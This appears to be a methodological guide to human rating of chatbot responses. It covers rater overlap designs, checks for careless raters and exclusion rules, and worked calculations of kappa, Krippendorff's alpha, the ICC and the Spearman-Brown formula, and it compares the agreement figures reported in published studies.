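In the simplest design, every rater scores every response. Differences in severity between raters then affect all models equally, and agreement is easy to calculate. The drawback is the amount of rater time needed. With 60 requests and four models there are 240 responses, so four raters would give 960 scores, which takes 80 hours at five minutes each. With two raters per response, it takes 40 hours.

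If raters share only some items, the organisers have to plan the overlap. In this invented example, each number is a rater's average score for a model.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 8 | 7 | – | – |
| Model X | – | 6 | 5 | – |
| Model Y | – | – | 6 | 7 |
| Model Z | 7 | – | – | 6 |

W averages 7.5 and Y averages 6.5, but the overlaps show that the gap comes from how harshly the raters score. B scores W one point lower than A does, and C scores X one point lower than B does, so C is two points harsher than A. C's 6 for Y is therefore equivalent to an 8 from A, the same as W. The scores for Z link D back to A and confirm that D is one point harsher than A.

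Now suppose the same people score the same models in two separate groups.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 8 | 7 | – | – |
| Model X | 7 | 6 | – | – |
| Model Y | – | – | 6 | 7 |
| Model Z | – | – | 5 | 6 |

If raters A and B score only W and X, and raters C and D score only Y and Z, the organisers can tell that W beats X and Y beats Z, but not whether W is better than Y. C and D may be a point harsher on average than A and B, or Y and Z may be a point worse than W and X. Both explanations fit the scores exactly, and more scores of the same kind would not help. The organisers would need someone from one group to score some of the responses assigned to the other group.

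Dividing the requests rather than the models is better still. Raters A and B could score all four models' responses to requests 1–15, B and C to requests 16–30, C and D to requests 31–45, and D and A to requests 46–60. This links the raters through shared requests, and each rater scores every model equally often.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested such designs in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* by drawing simulated studies from nearly 140,000 professional ratings of translations. They measured how often a repeated study would rank systems in the same order where the original had found a significant difference. For English–German, the order was repeated about twice as often when one rater scored all the systems' translations of a text as when the translations were assigned without grouping.

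In their own data, seven English–German raters worked in rotating groups of three (ABC, BCD, CDE and so on), while the six English–Chinese raters formed two groups with no texts in common. The English–Chinese systems could still be compared because both groups scored every system. But if one group gave lower scores overall, its texts might have been harder to translate or its raters harsher.

For a fixed number of ratings, Riley and colleagues got more stable rankings from rating each translation once than from rating half as many twice. Rating each response once suits expert raters and studies that only rank models. Checking an automatic judge requires several raters per response, and even a ranking study needs more than one rater on some responses to calculate agreement.

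### Catching careless raters with bad responses

A common check is to include a few excellent responses and remove raters who score them low, but someone who gives everything a 9 will pass. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) solves this with a deliberately bad chatbot.

Each crowdworker held six live conversations in random order, five with ordinary chatbots and one with a deliberately bad one, without knowing which was which. The bad chatbot picked replies at random from other conversations and replaced some of the words, producing lines such as "I have broken have a job." Workers had to send at least ten messages in each conversation, and afterward they rated seven statements on a continuous scale from 0 to 100. The statements included that the conversation was fun and that the chatbot kept repeating itself.

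Ji and colleagues then compared each worker's ratings of the bad chatbot with their ratings of the others, and discarded the worker's data if the difference was not statistically significant (p ≥ 0.05). A worker who entered random numbers would rarely pass, and one who gave everything the same score would fail. A harsh worker or one with unusual tastes could pass easily, because the test did not require agreement with other workers.

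In the first run, 173 of 249 workers passed (69.5%). In an exact repeat, 139 of 248 passed (56.0%). When two workers who had passed talked to the same chatbots, their ratings typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.7. Among workers who had failed, agreement was close to random.

Workers rated ten chatbots in each run. After standardising each worker's scores to allow for differences in harshness, Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.969 between the chatbots' average scores in the two runs. This correlation applies to whole chatbots, not to single responses or conversations. Each average combined more than 500 ratings, so most random error cancelled out.

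Ranks can also change despite a correlation this high. One chatbot fell from eighth to tenth, and another rose from sixth to fourth. The ten chatbots differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

The method needs some adaptation for scoring single responses from 1 to 10. A nonsense response would catch raters who don't read at all, but not those who skim. A fluent response with one wrong number in the conclusion is a harder test, as long as the rubric makes clear that the error should lower the score. In the translation batches that Mathur and colleagues analysed, every 100 items included 70 ordinary translations and 30 checks, made up of 10 damaged copies, 10 human translations and 10 repeats. Scores for checks like these should not count towards any model's average.

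### Scoring the same responses again

Smyth and Tsichlaki also measured a rater's consistency over time by having 20 of the 60 responses scored again, in a new random order, four weeks after the first scoring. Kappa between the old and new scores was 0.69 for accuracy, 0.75 for overall quality and 0.80 for the reliability of the information.

For accuracy, the two raters agreed better with each other (0.81) than the retested rater did with their own earlier scores. This is surprising, but with only 20 responses, one or two changed scores could account for the difference. Retesting 50 or more responses would give a more useful estimate. The delay also matters, because raters who see a duplicate an hour later may remember their first score.

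Some retest figures measure more than rater consistency. Xiao and colleagues sent the same messages to the chatbots again after three days and had the new responses scored. The overall score was the same in 65% to 85% of cases, depending on the chatbot. When it differed, the chatbot may have written a better or worse response, or the raters may have scored similar responses differently.

### When to exclude a rater

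A few careless raters can change a result. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, used ChatEval, a platform on which crowdworkers choose the better of two responses. On one set of 200 requests, the strong chatbot Blender narrowly lost to ConvAI2, a much weaker one. Lee and colleagues read through the choices and found 54 in which a worker had preferred a clearly worse response, all made by the same seven workers. Each request received three votes, so these 54 were about 9% of the total, enough to decide a close comparison.

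The seven workers also agreed with other people less often than chance would predict, which suggests they were guessing. But about 1,000 people took part, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a few could look this bad by chance. They also found the problem because they were investigating a peculiar result. If organisers look for bad raters only when the expected winner loses, their exclusions will favour it.

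The rules should therefore be in writing before anyone sees the scores, and apply to every rater. Fair grounds for exclusion include:

- failing to score damaged responses lower than the originals
- giving very different scores to duplicates, beyond a limit set in advance
- finishing long responses faster than anyone could read them
- copying explanations from one response to another

Disagreeing with the other raters is not on the list because a lone low score may be right, as with the warm foot bath. Removing raters who disagree also always raises agreement, whether or not the remaining scores are better. Low agreement is a good reason to check a rater's test items and read their explanations, but not to delete their scores.

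Harshness is also a poor reason to exclude a rater, because the organisers can correct for it later. Song and colleagues excluded every Chinese-to-English passage worked on by one translator who had marked significantly more errors than the others, which reduced the set from 377 passages to 220. The extra errors could reflect either poor judgement or close reading. They sensibly also calculated how consistently people marked errors with this translator included, and the results were similar.

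Organisers should report how many raters they excluded, why, and whether restoring those raters' scores changes the ranking of models. Whether to pay excluded raters is a separate decision. Ji and colleagues could still pay workers whose data they discarded, since an honest person can fail a statistical test.

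## Calculating agreement between raters, with worked examples

Agreement between raters can mean that they gave a response nearly the same score, or that they agreed about which responses were better. *Evaluating implementation of the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines*, a plan for rating the policies of scientific journals, reports both kinds of agreement because one can be high while the other is low.

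In this invented example, three raters score six responses from 1 to 10.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.00 |
| Response 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.33 |
| Response 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Response 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Response 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.00 |
| Response 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| Rater's average | 6.00 | 5.67 | 4.00 | 5.22 |

All three see much the same differences in quality, but C is harsher than the others.

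### Percentages and correlation

Three raters form three pairs, and each pair scored six responses, so there are 18 comparisons. The two scores are identical in 2 of them (11%) and at most one point apart in 9 (50%).

These percentages are easy to understand, but they don't account for agreement by chance. If nearly all responses deserve a 7 or an 8, two people who pick one of those numbers at random will always be within a point of each other. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give a similar example in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, where only 10 of 100 responses meet a yes-or-no criterion, so a judge that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

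The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 0.94 for A and B, 0.96 for A and C, and 0.97 for B and C. A and C never give the same score, but their correlation is nearly perfect because a constant gap between two raters does not lower it. Using less of the scale does not necessarily lower it either, so someone who scores from 4 to 7 can correlate perfectly with someone who scores from 1 to 10. Correlation is therefore a reasonable check on whether raters rank responses alike, but not on whether they mean the same thing by a 5.

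### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of responses on which two raters agree exactly, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater's scores were randomly reordered. For A and C, *p*ₒ is 0 and *p*ₑ is 0.083, which gives a kappa of −0.09, slightly worse than chance. A and C rank the responses almost identically, but ordinary kappa treats any two different scores as complete disagreement, so 7 against 8 counts as much as 1 against 10.

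Weighted kappa takes the size of the gap into account. With quadratic weights, the usual choice, it is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where *D*ₒ is the average squared gap between the two raters' scores for the same response. *D*ₑ is the average squared gap after matching every score from one rater with every score from the other. A and C differ by 2, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 2 points, so *D*ₒ is (4 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 4 + 4)/6 = 4.33. The 36 possible matches have an average squared gap of 13. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 4.33/13 = 0.67. It is 0.93 for A and B and 0.74 for B and C, an average of 0.78.

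Quadratic weights square the difference between two ratings, so a disagreement of 1 against 10 counts 81 times as much as 7 against 8. With linear weights it counts nine times as much, and the kappa for A and C falls from 0.67 to 0.32. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which weights they used.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, but works for any number of raters. *D*ₒ is now the average squared gap over all 18 comparisons, which is 2.67. *D*ₑ is the average squared gap over all 153 possible pairs of scores in the table, regardless of rater or response, which is 10.95. Alpha is therefore 1 − 2.67/10.95 = 0.76.

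Alpha can also be calculated when some scores are missing. If C had skipped response 6, the scores from A and B would still form a pair, and alpha would be 0.75. This calculation uses the interval version, which treats each step on the scale as equally large. The ordinal version uses only the order of the scores and how often each occurs.

Comparing alpha with a correlation helps identify the cause of low agreement. In the example, alpha is 0.76 and the average correlation is 0.96, and C's harshness accounts for most of the difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public-sector work, made this comparison for three models used as judges. For some qualities, alpha was low and the rank correlation was about as low. The judges therefore disagreed about which responses were better, and correcting for severity would not have helped.

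### The intraclass correlation

To estimate the ICC, the share of variation that comes from differences between items, researchers first calculate three mean squares, which are measures of spread:

- **Items:** the variance of the six response averages, multiplied by the number of raters. This is 5.14 × 3 = 15.42.
- **Raters:** the variance of the three raters' averages, multiplied by the number of responses. This is 1.15 × 6 = 6.89.
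- **Error:** what remains of each score after subtracting the effects of the response and the rater. The squares of these remainders add up to 2.22, and dividing by (6 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 10 gives 0.22.

With *M* for a mean square, *n* items and *k* raters, the three most useful versions are

$$\text{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{error}}}{M_{\text{items}} + (k-1)M_{\text{error}} + k(M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{error}})/n}$$

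$$\text{ICC}(C,1) = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{error}}}{M_{\text{items}} + (k-1)M_{\text{error}}}$$

$$\text{ICC}(A,k) = \frac{M_{\text{items}} - M_{\text{error}}}{M_{\text{items}} + (M_{\text{raters}} - M_{\text{error}})/n}$$

*A* stands for absolute agreement and *C* for consistency, which ignores differences in severity. A 1 means the figure is for one rater's scores, and a *k* means it is for the average of *k* raters' scores.

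The formulas are easier to follow after converting the mean squares into variances. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) gives the item mean square as an estimate of *k* times the item variance plus the error variance, so the item variance is (15.42 − 0.22)/3 = 5.07. Similarly, the variance of rater severity is (6.89 − 0.22)/6 = 1.11. The error variance is 0.22.

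| Version | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, absolute agreement | 5.07 / (5.07 + 1.11 + 0.22) | 0.79 |
| One rater, consistency | 5.07 / (5.07 + 0.22) | 0.96 |
| Average of three raters, absolute agreement | 5.07 / (5.07 + (1.11 + 0.22)/3) | 0.92 |

Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both absolute agreement and consistency when raters differ in severity, because a gap between the two is a sign of such differences. They also suggest dividing the rater mean square by the error mean square. This ratio would be about 1 if all raters were equally severe. Here it is 31, and equally severe raters would produce a ratio that high in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

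Absolute agreement is the right version if the goal is to check whether responses meet a standard, or if different raters score different models. Consistency is enough if every rater scores every response and only the ranking matters. If each response has its own set of raters, only absolute agreement makes sense, because nobody can separate a rater's severity from other errors.

In many studies, raters score some of the same responses but not all of them. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, warn against analysing such data as if every rater had scored every response, or as if no two responses had a rater in common. The variances can still be estimated from incomplete data, but not with the simple formulas above.

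Statistical software may also require you to classify the raters as "random" (a sample of people who could have done the job) or "fixed" (the only raters of interest). In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) use the same formulas for both and say the choice affects how far the result generalises. Ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should seldom, if ever, treat raters as fixed. That seems right for chatbot studies, since readers want to know how another competent panel would have rated the responses.

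### Six good responses

Now suppose better chatbots write responses 3 to 6, and each rater adds 2 points to response 3, 3 to response 4, 4 to response 5 and 6 to response 6.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.00 |
| Response 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.33 |
| Response 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 7.67 |
| Response 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 8.00 |
| Response 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.00 |
| Response 6 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8.33 |
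| Rater's average | 8.50 | 8.17 | 6.50 | 7.72 |

The gap between any two raters is the same as before on every response. The mean squares for raters and error are still 6.89 and 0.22, but the mean square for items has fallen from 15.42 to 0.72.

| | Mixed responses | Good responses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 11% | 11% |
| Within one point | 50% | 50% |
| Average correlation | 0.96 | 0.43 |
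| Average quadratic weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| ICC, one rater, absolute agreement | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| ICC, one rater, consistency | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| ICC, average of three, absolute agreement | 0.92 | 0.27 |

As chatbots improve, their responses become more alike, as in the earlier example of leading models. Agreement statistics will therefore tend to fall, even if the raters and their training stay the same.

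The low figures still mean that these scores are a poor guide to which of the six responses is best. But they are not evidence that the raters were careless, and more training might achieve little. The scores do support the conclusion that all six responses are fairly good.

Alpha falls below zero because two scores for the same response differ more, on average, than two scores picked from anywhere in the table. Scores for the same response always come from different raters, often including C, while scores picked from the whole table sometimes come from the same rater. When the responses are nearly equal in quality, one rater's scores are closer together than different raters' scores for one response. This may partly explain the negative alphas in the voice-agent study, where the raters' averages were far apart and many scores were near the top of the scale.

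Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to bunched scores. With quadratic weights on the full ten-point scale, it is 0.86 for the mixed responses and 0.91 for the good ones. AC2 shows how close raters' scores are, but a value of 0.91 does not mean that raters can tell the good responses apart.

The ICC is also easy to raise without improving the raters' agreement. If the organisers add one damaged response to the six good ones, and the raters give it 3, 3 and 1, the single-rater ICC for absolute agreement rises from 0.11 to 0.76. Organisers who hide bad responses in a session to catch careless raters should therefore exclude those responses from the agreement calculation.

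### The same effect in real ratings

*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) reports expert ratings of students rather than chatbots. In one set of conversations, medical students advised an actor playing a parent who was hesitant about vaccinating a three-month-old baby. Four communication experts divided 53 conversations among themselves and gave each student an overall score from 1 to 5.

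To check agreement, all four experts scored five of the conversations and two of them scored a sixth, giving 31 pairs of scores. The scores were identical in 42% of pairs and within one point in 94%. Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24.

Hallmen and André attribute the low alpha to the narrow range of quality in the six conversations. For other conversations from the same set, each scored by two experts, ICCs were 0.77 to 0.85, which suggests the experts could tell good conversations from bad ones. The explanation is plausible, but six conversations are too few to estimate alpha precisely, and the low value may be partly due to chance.

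In a second set of conversations, four school counselling experts all rated the same 24 exchanges between student teachers and parents on a four-point scale for helpfulness. Exact agreement was 47% and agreement within one point was 97%, only slightly higher than for the vaccination conversations, but alpha was more than twice as high, at 0.52. Whether the two panels appear about equally reliable or one appears much worse therefore depends on which measure is reported.

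The same thing can happen with chatbot responses. In Li and colleagues' study of grading scales, the average scores of people and judge models differed by 8.5% of the 0–5 scale on MT-Bench and by 11.1% across all six tests. Despite the smaller gap, the ICC was lower on MT-Bench, at 0.517 compared with 0.853 overall. The most likely reason is that the MT-Bench responses were closer together in quality than the full set, which also included items such as pairs of sentences with very similar or very different meanings.

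### How many raters a target needs

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how far averaging several raters' scores raises reliability:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}$$

*R*₁ is the reliability of one rater's scores, and *R*ₖ is the reliability of the average of *k* raters' scores. The formula follows because averaging divides the error variance by *k*. In the first worked example, it converts a single-rater ICC of 0.79 into 0.92 for the average of three raters' scores, which matches the direct calculation. Solved for *R*₁, it gives the single-rater reliabilities implied by the panel results of Li and colleagues.

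The school counselling data provide another check. The ICC was 0.53 for one expert, so the formula predicts

$$\frac{4 \times 0.53}{1 + 3 \times 0.53} = \frac{2.12}{2.59} = 0.82$$

for the average of four, which is the figure that Hallmen and André report. The match is a check on the arithmetic, not independent evidence, since both ICCs come from the same variances.

To find how many raters a target reliability *T* requires, rearrange the formula and round up:

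$$k = \frac{T(1 - R_1)}{R_1(1 - T)}$$

| Reliability of one rater | Raters for 0.7 | Raters for 0.8 | Raters for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.42 | 4 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.53 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.79 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The row for 0.42 corresponds to a single student scoring MT-Bench responses from 0 to 10 in the study by Li and colleagues. Raising the target from 0.8 to 0.9 more than doubles the number of raters needed in most rows.

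The choice between an ICC for absolute agreement and one for consistency can matter even more. For the six good responses, one rater's ICC for absolute agreement is 0.11, and it would take the average of 32 raters' scores to reach 0.8. One rater's ICC for consistency is 0.43, and six raters would be enough. If all raters score all responses and the aim is only to rank them, the organisers can use the consistency ICC and recruit 26 fewer raters.

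Human scores used to check an automatic judge need high reliability, because unreliable scores limit how closely any judge can correlate with them. Hallmen and André use the square root of the reliability as a rough guide to this limit. The scores of a single school counselling expert had a reliability of 0.53, so even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about √0.53 = 0.73 with them. Averaging the scores of all four experts raises the reliability to 0.82 and the limit to about √0.82 = 0.91.

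The formula assumes that extra raters are about as good as the existing ones and make independent errors, so it does not account for mistakes the whole panel shares.

### Why verbal labels mislead

Many researchers describe agreement figures in words. For kappa, they often use Landis and Koch's labels. Koo and Li suggest a different set for the ICC.

| Landis and Koch | | Koo and Li | |
|---|---|---|---|
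| 0–0.20 | Slight | Below 0.50 | Poor |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | 0.50–0.75 | Moderate |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | 0.75–0.90 | Good |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Above 0.90 | Excellent |
| 0.81–1 | Almost perfect | | |

A value of 0.65 is "substantial" on the left and "moderate" on the right. Researchers who use Krippendorff's alpha often discard data below 0.667, so by that convention 0.65 is too low even for tentative conclusions. Labels also differ for the same statistic. *Reliability of Diagnosis and Clinical Efficacy of Cranial Osteopathy*, a review of medical studies, counts any ICC above 0.75 as "excellent", while Koo and Li call 0.80 only "good".

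The cut-offs also give different labels to results that hardly differ. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the judge models that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other had kappas from 0.781 to 0.816. Some of these are "substantial" and others "almost perfect", though a difference of 0.035 has little practical meaning.

A researcher can change the label by choosing another version of the statistic. The 12 scores from raters A and C in the first table give a kappa of −0.09 without weights (worse than chance), 0.32 with linear weights ("fair") and 0.67 with quadratic weights ("substantial"). *Development and psychometric evaluation of an instrument measuring ambulance nurses' adherence* applies the left-hand labels to linear weights, but other papers may use them with quadratic weights, which often give higher values. Ten Hove and colleagues warn that researchers could search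 for the coefficient that makes their method look best.

An ICC depends on the responses as well as the raters, so a label such as "good" or "poor" can mislead if it is read as a description of the raters alone. By Koo and Li's labels, the reliability of a single rater is "good" in the first worked example and "poor" in the second, although the gaps between raters are identical. Koo and Li say that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability, and that a low ICC may reflect a lack of variety among the items.

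Koo and Li (2016) recommend at least three raters and 30 varied items for a reliability study. Those minimums are sound, but the items should vary in quality about as much as those in the real study. An ICC from 30 responses chosen to range from terrible to superb is weak evidence of how well the same raters can tell the best chatbots apart.

### What to report

A reader can interpret an agreement figure only with some information about how the researchers obtained it. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 24 recent papers on automatic judges and found that most left out important choices, such as how they handled ties and invalid answers. For human scores from 1 to 10, a report should include:

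- the statistic and its exact version, such as "ICC for absolute agreement, one rater" or "quadratic weighted kappa"
- the number of raters and responses, and who scored what
- how many responses received each score, and each rater's average
- exact agreement and agreement within one point
- a 95% confidence interval
- the number of missing scores and the reasons for them
- separate results for each category and criterion

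Hallmen and André quote the ICCs of 0.77 to 0.85 for the vaccination conversations without saying whether they apply to one expert or to the average of two. If they apply to the average, the ICCs for one expert are 0.63 to 0.74.

The number of missing scores matters because raters tend to skip the hardest responses. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that a kappa of 0.7 after leaving out 40% of the items is not comparable with a kappa of 0.7 after leaving out 5%.

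Confidence intervals for the ICC are often much wider than readers expect. In the first worked example, the single-rater ICC is 0.79, but the standard formula gives an interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.97, which covers all four of Koo and Li's labels, from poor to excellent. The interval is this wide because the example has only six responses, and three raters are too few to show precisely how much severity varies between people. In an example from Koo and Li with 30 items and three raters, the ICC is 0.932 and the interval is 0.879 to 0.965. They advise judging reliability by the interval rather than the ICC estimate alone.

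The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for weighted kappa or alpha is the bootstrap. A program draws responses at random from the study, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the statistic. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend drawing whole responses with all their scores, because one misunderstanding can affect several criteria, and treating those scores as independent makes the interval too narrow. Every round uses the same raters, so the interval does not reflect how much the result would change with a different panel.

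Results by category are necessary because pooling can hide weak agreement. On the 0–5 scale, the average of the six judge models tested by Li and colleagues had an ICC of 0.944 across all the tests, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on news summaries. Large differences between items on the easier tests raise the pooled figure, which Li and colleagues call a "reliability illusion".

A combined kappa can also hide low agreement on one criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a rubric with two yes-or-no criteria. One is common and easy to judge, with a kappa of 0.9, and the other is rare and difficult, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa of about 0.85, while averaging the two kappas gives 0.55. If the rare criterion is dangerous medical advice, readers most need to see the 0.2.

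## How much human raters of chatbot responses agree

One person's score for the overall quality of a chatbot response usually has a reliability of 0.3 to 0.6. Published figures often look much better because many researchers report the reliability of an average over several raters. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for a single rater makes such figures comparable:

$$R_1 = \frac{R_k}{k - (k-1)R_k}$$

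### Scores from 0 to 10

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, asked tutors to score replies to schoolchildren's mistakes in mathematics. In one conversation, a child says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. Some replies came from GPT-4o and others from human tutors. The raters scored each reply from 0 to 10 for how useful, how caring and how human it sounded, without knowing how it had been produced.

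Four PhD students scored two sets of 20 conversations. A different pair of undergraduates also scored each set, so every reply had six scores. The figures in the one-tutor columns are converted values.

| ICC | Set A: six tutors | Set A: one tutor | Set B: six tutors | Set B: one tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Useful | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Caring | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
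| Human-sounding | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

The average of six tutors' scores is good enough for most purposes, but more of the variation in a single tutor's scores comes from error than from real differences between responses. Tutors agreed least about whether a response sounded human, even though they had a definition. For example, a novice in the study replied to a mistake with "no, incorrect. What is 6x9?", and people could easily disagree about whether that sounds human.

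The difference between the sets is probably chance. With only 20 conversations, a 95% interval around 0.42 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

These figures are close to the 0.57 for all items and 0.42 for MT-Bench that Li and colleagues reported for one student scoring from 0 to 10.

### The same raters answering different questions

Agreement can vary widely within one panel. In *Evaluating the Competence of AI Chatbots in Answering Patient-Oriented Frequently Asked Questions* (Yüceer-Çetiner, Kazan and colleagues, 2025), three oral surgeons judged 60 responses about jaw surgery, 20 each from GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which chatbot wrote which response.

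For ratings on a 1–5 scale, the ICC was 0.338 for overall quality and 0.641 for empathy. The surgeons also answered a yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot appropriately advised the patient to see a professional. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.931 for this question. The surgeons' totals imply that all three gave the same answer for 57 of the 60 responses.

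The ICCs must be for one surgeon rather than the average of three. The paper does not specify this, but the confidence interval for overall quality, 0.178 to 0.502, fits a single-rater ICC and would be much wider for an average.

Overall quality combined accuracy and completeness in one number, so one surgeon could mark down an omission that another thought trivial. Raters had less room to disagree about referral advice, which is either in the response or not. The quality scores also covered a narrower range (3 to 5) than the empathy scores (2 to 5), which lowers an ICC whatever the criterion. The paper's label for the yes-or-no question, "clinical appropriateness", is too broad, because a response with a false claim about recovery could still pass by recommending a surgeon.

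*Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses* reports a similar pattern for dental questions. The ICC for the average of three evaluators' ratings was 0.349 for overall quality and 0.486 for clinical accuracy. It was higher for the checklists on how easy a response was to understand (0.636) and to act on (0.709).

The 0.349 for quality describes the average of three evaluators' scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the surgeons' 0.338. The equivalent figure for one evaluator is 0.349 / (3 − 2 × 0.349) = 0.15, less than half the surgeons' figure. The four chatbots' quality scores still differed significantly (p < 0.001).

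### Two studies with very high agreement

*CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots respond safely to students in different circumstances, such as a depressed teenager who has just failed a test. Ten experts each scored 4,000 responses from 1 to 5 for recognising risk, showing empathy and suiting the student. The experts' agreement (ICC) was 0.86 for risk, 0.82 for empathy, 0.84 for suitability and 0.87 for the average of the three scores.

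The ICC of 0.87 is almost certainly for one expert rather than the average of ten, though the paper again doesn't specify which. Krippendorff's alpha, which describes individual scores, was 0.82. If 0.87 were for the average of ten experts, the ICC for one would be 0.40, and alpha should also be near 0.40.

The rubric may be part of the reason, because it described all five scores for each criterion. To score 5 for recognising risk, for example, a response had to give detailed ways to help, including emergency measures where appropriate. Raters who were unsure could also consult the person in charge, which makes scores more alike but less independent.

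For every criterion in CASTLE, in both Chinese and English, the ICC is exactly 0.05 above alpha and 0.02 above the average correlation between two raters. Real scores seldom produce such a regular pattern. Each expert also received only $100 for work that would take 67 hours at one minute per response. Someone should reanalyse the raw scores before researchers treat CASTLE as a standard to match.

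*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports the highest agreement. Nine people scored 300 responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The average correlation between two raters was 0.967. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.996 for the average of all nine raters' scores, which is equivalent to about 0.97 for a single rater.

The responses came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a very weak model. It may have answered one question correctly and written nonsense for the next, which would make it easy for raters to agree. This is an inference, because Tiwari does not report the spread of the human scores.

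The nine raters must have been unusually precise, because a wide spread in response quality cannot fully explain a correlation of 0.967. That correlation requires the variance of quality to be about 29 times the error variance. If raters' errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, quality would need a standard deviation of 27. With errors of 10 points, it would need 54, but the maximum possible on a 0–100 scale is 50. The paper contains no information on who the raters were or how they prepared.

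### Reported figures side by side

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored models' interpretations of what someone had said on three criteria, using a 1–5 scale. The ICC for a single rater, ignoring differences in how harshly raters scored, was 0.49 to 0.55.

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), people rated other people's conversations with recommendation chatbots on 18 qualities. The reliability of a single rater's scores ranged from 0.12 for how human the chatbot seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. The paper also gives an ICC of 0.00 for 17 of the 18 qualities, although alpha is as high as 0.28. The two statistics are normally close, so the zeros probably come from a failed estimate.

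In *Bringing Pedagogy into Focus* (2025), two graduate students in education rated the answers of virtual teaching assistants. They practised on 20 responses, and the researchers then clarified the rubric. The ICC was 0.81 after 80 responses and 0.78 at the end. If 0.78 describes the average of the two raters, the ICC for a single rater is 0.64.

The table combines these results with those above and some from earlier sections. A tilde (~) marks a converted value. Alpha and kappa are in the one-rater column because they describe individual scores.

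| Study | Scale | Who scored what | Statistic | One rater | Panel average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | 0–10 | 6 tutors, two sets of 20 tutoring replies | ICC, absolute agreement | ~0.42, ~0.36 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| Li and colleagues, all tests | 0–10 | 12 students, 150 mixed items | ICC | ~0.57 | 0.941 |
| Li and colleagues, MT-Bench | 0–10 | 12 students, 25 items | ICC | ~0.42 | 0.895 |
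| Tiwari | 0–100 | 9 people, 300 responses | ICC, absolute agreement | ~0.97 | 0.996 |
| Jia and colleagues | 1–5 | 10 experts, 4,000 responses | ICC | 0.87 | ~0.99 |
| Gu and colleagues, accuracy | 1–5 | 5 pain specialists, 300 responses | ICC, absolute agreement | 0.87–0.88 | ~0.97 |
| Yüceer-Çetiner and colleagues, quality | 1–5 | 3 surgeons, 60 responses | ICC | 0.34 | ~0.61 |
| Yüceer-Çetiner and colleagues, empathy | 1–5 | As above | ICC | 0.64 | ~0.84 |
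| Yüceer-Çetiner and colleagues, referral advice | Yes/no | As above | Fleiss' kappa | 0.93 | – |
| *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, quality | 1–5 | 3 evaluators, dental questions | ICC | ~0.15 | 0.35 |
| The same study, two checklists | Checklist | As above | ICC | ~0.37, ~0.45 | 0.64, 0.71 |
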